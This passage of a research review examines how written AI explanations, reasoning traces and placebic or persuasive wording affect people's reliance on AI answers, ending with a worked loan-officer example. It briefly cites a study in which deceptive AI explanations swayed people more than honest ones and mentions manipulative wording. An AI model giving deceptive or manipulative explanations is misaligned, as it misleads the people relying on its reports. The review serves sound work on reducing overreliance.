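The effect of rationales also depended on the type of criterion. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, separates objective criteria, which are quantifiable, from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgement. Evaluators followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often than those without on subjective criteria, but there was no significant difference on objective criteria. The rationales seem to have had the most influence where recommendations were hardest to verify.

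*LLM4Trust* (2026), a much smaller experiment, had more encouraging results. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's reasons. With the reasons, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher. But if the model was usually right, they could have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often.

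### Showing users a reasoning trace

Palod and colleagues gave five groups of 25 people, all of whom had finished secondary school, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person got eight problems, most of them too hard for participants to solve. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of each participant's problems incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

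| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw traces accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone, so the researchers' own figures don't show that traces make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, as they conclude. People with traces also judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall, the same as people with two-sided arguments, although the researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

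Most of the differences are too small for firm conclusions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between any two groups has a standard error of about seven points. Two-sided arguments reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, which could easily be chance. Acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher with traces, about 2.2 times the standard error, but this was the largest of eight comparisons with the answer-only group.

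Comparing the full trace with its summary comes close to testing the effect of length alone. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than people who saw the summary, but again the differences could be due to chance. Participants may not have read the full traces. The researchers expected a session to last about 20 minutes, which allows at most two and a half minutes per problem. A person can read about 600 words in that time, and traces for problems like these are often much longer.

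Participants rated only 56.5% of the traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% of the one-sided arguments. A different model had written those arguments afterwards, so the texts that people found most helpful for this purpose did not record how the answer was produced.

### Do people believe the text or just notice it?

There are two main explanations for why a written explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer. They may read it and find it persuasive, or they may skip it and assume that an AI able to write so much must know what it is doing. The two accounts predict different results in an experiment:

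| What researchers could do | If people find the text persuasive | If its presence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Record reading time | People who read more accept more | Acceptance rises even among people who barely look |
| Replace the reasons with empty text | The increase disappears | The increase remains |
| Add a contradiction | Acceptance falls | Nothing changes |
| Make the wording more persuasive | Acceptance rises further | Nothing changes |

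Data on reading mostly suggest that people read the explanations and are persuaded by them. Spillner and colleagues' participants took longest and followed the AI most when they had a text explanation. Lane and colleagues tracked evaluators' mouse movements as a sign of engagement. The 2024 version of their paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, reports that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's advice agreed with it more on subjective criteria but overrode it more on objective ones, particularly when it recommended rejection. People chose how closely to engage, so these are only correlations, but they are hard to explain if nobody was reading.

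However, an explanation can sometimes affect people's trust in an AI or their agreement with it even when it gives no information. Researchers call such explanations placebic. An example is "The application scored 71 because the system assessed it as a 71." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes several studies of them. In one, placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI compared with no explanation. In another, about healthy choices, they changed trust as much as real explanations did. In a third, they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. A short empty sentence may not affect people in the same way as a page of fluent reasons, though.

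*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of empty text, used two language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations did not make their judgements more accurate. The researchers report that the models' stated confidence rose, and they attribute this to the presence of text, whatever it said. In one of the five experiments, however, adding an explanation to feature weights and accuracy figures raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could be chance. The results also can't show how people behave, because a language model processes all the text it receives, whereas people may skip some of it.

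Reactions to contradictions provide some evidence that at least some people read the explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. But the contradictions arose naturally in explanations for particular questions, and those questions might have made people suspicious for other reasons. Planting contradictions at random would be a stronger test. Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction came closer to that, but they used it only where the AI already agreed with participants.

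Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasively explanations were worded while keeping their length similar. Their 320 participants followed the AI more with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but more persuasive versions did not increase this further. People took longest to decide after the most persuasive version, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they may have read it and found it off-putting rather than responded only to the presence of an explanation. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones, so content can matter a great deal.

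The two accounts probably describe different people, or the same people on different cases. Neither account requires information overload, and Warren and colleagues and Palod and colleagues report measures of things such as confidence, trust and usefulness, not cognitive load. In a working-paper version, Lane and Boussioux (2025) refer to the "high cognitive load" of screening proposals quickly. But evaluators in all three groups had to screen quickly, so comparing the groups doesn't show whether load made the rationales more influential.

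The bank could test both accounts by randomly giving officers the normal text, an uninformative text of the same length, a text that gets the applicant's income wrong, or no text, and recording how long each text stays on the screen. It should use old applications so that the test doesn't affect real applicants. If officers who look for two seconds accept more predictions with the uninformative text than with no text, the mere presence of text is influencing them, and the bank should consider hiding the explanation. If only careful readers accept more predictions, hiding or shortening the explanation may not be enough, and the bank needs to change its content.

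### What a written explanation should contain

Putting the answer first suits people who read only the opening sentence, as some tired users do. But a reader who gets the answer immediately may see less reason to continue, so the fact most worth checking should come next. None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of the answer's position.

Some evidence favors giving reasons that people can check. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' experiment quoted the documents and did not clearly increase overreliance, while those in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, and the quoting explanations weren't short (the one about windmills had more than 150 words). The evidence for brevity comes mainly from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations increased confidence without a matching increase in accuracy. Marusich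 and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which limiting the length of a model's text could make it less persuasive, which helps when the aim is to get people to check.

Links probably work better when the relevant passage opens on the same screen. About two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened every document, while Kim and colleagues' participants seldom followed links to other websites. The experiments differed in other ways too, and neither compared a link to an exact passage with a link to a whole document. Still, an officer with only a few seconds is more likely to check a highlighted line than to search a ten-page statement.

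Showing users conflicting arguments or several responses may reduce overreliance, but the evidence is uncertain. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, though the difference could be due to chance. In *Adjust for Trust*, counterarguments reduced overreliance when the AI showed them to people who trusted it highly. In *Why Would You Suggest That* (2024), false explanations reduced trust when people could compare several responses, but when people saw one response at a time, they tended to trust it whatever kind of explanation it had. That study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether comparing responses leads to better decisions.

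The bank could also leave the reasons out. *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests doing this when people screen proposals, or having the AI write the strongest case for a proposal before anyone scores it, to offset evaluators' tendency to focus on risks. But loan officers need to find wrong facts, and a score without reasons gives them no facts to check.

A text for the loan officer that combined these choices might read:

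> The recommendation is to decline this application, which scored 71 against a cut-off of 60. The income of £30,000 is low for a loan of £12,000 (bank statement, page 2), and the applicant missed a card payment on 4 April (card record, line 9). In the applicant's favour, they have worked for one employer for six years (employer's letter, paragraph 1). A second model scored this application 57.

She could read it in about 14 seconds, which leaves 26 to open one of the links. The bank's software should fill in the figures and links from its own records so the language model can't invent them. The last line is useful only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both used the same wrong payment record, they could agree on a wrong score, and the officer would have even less reason to check it.
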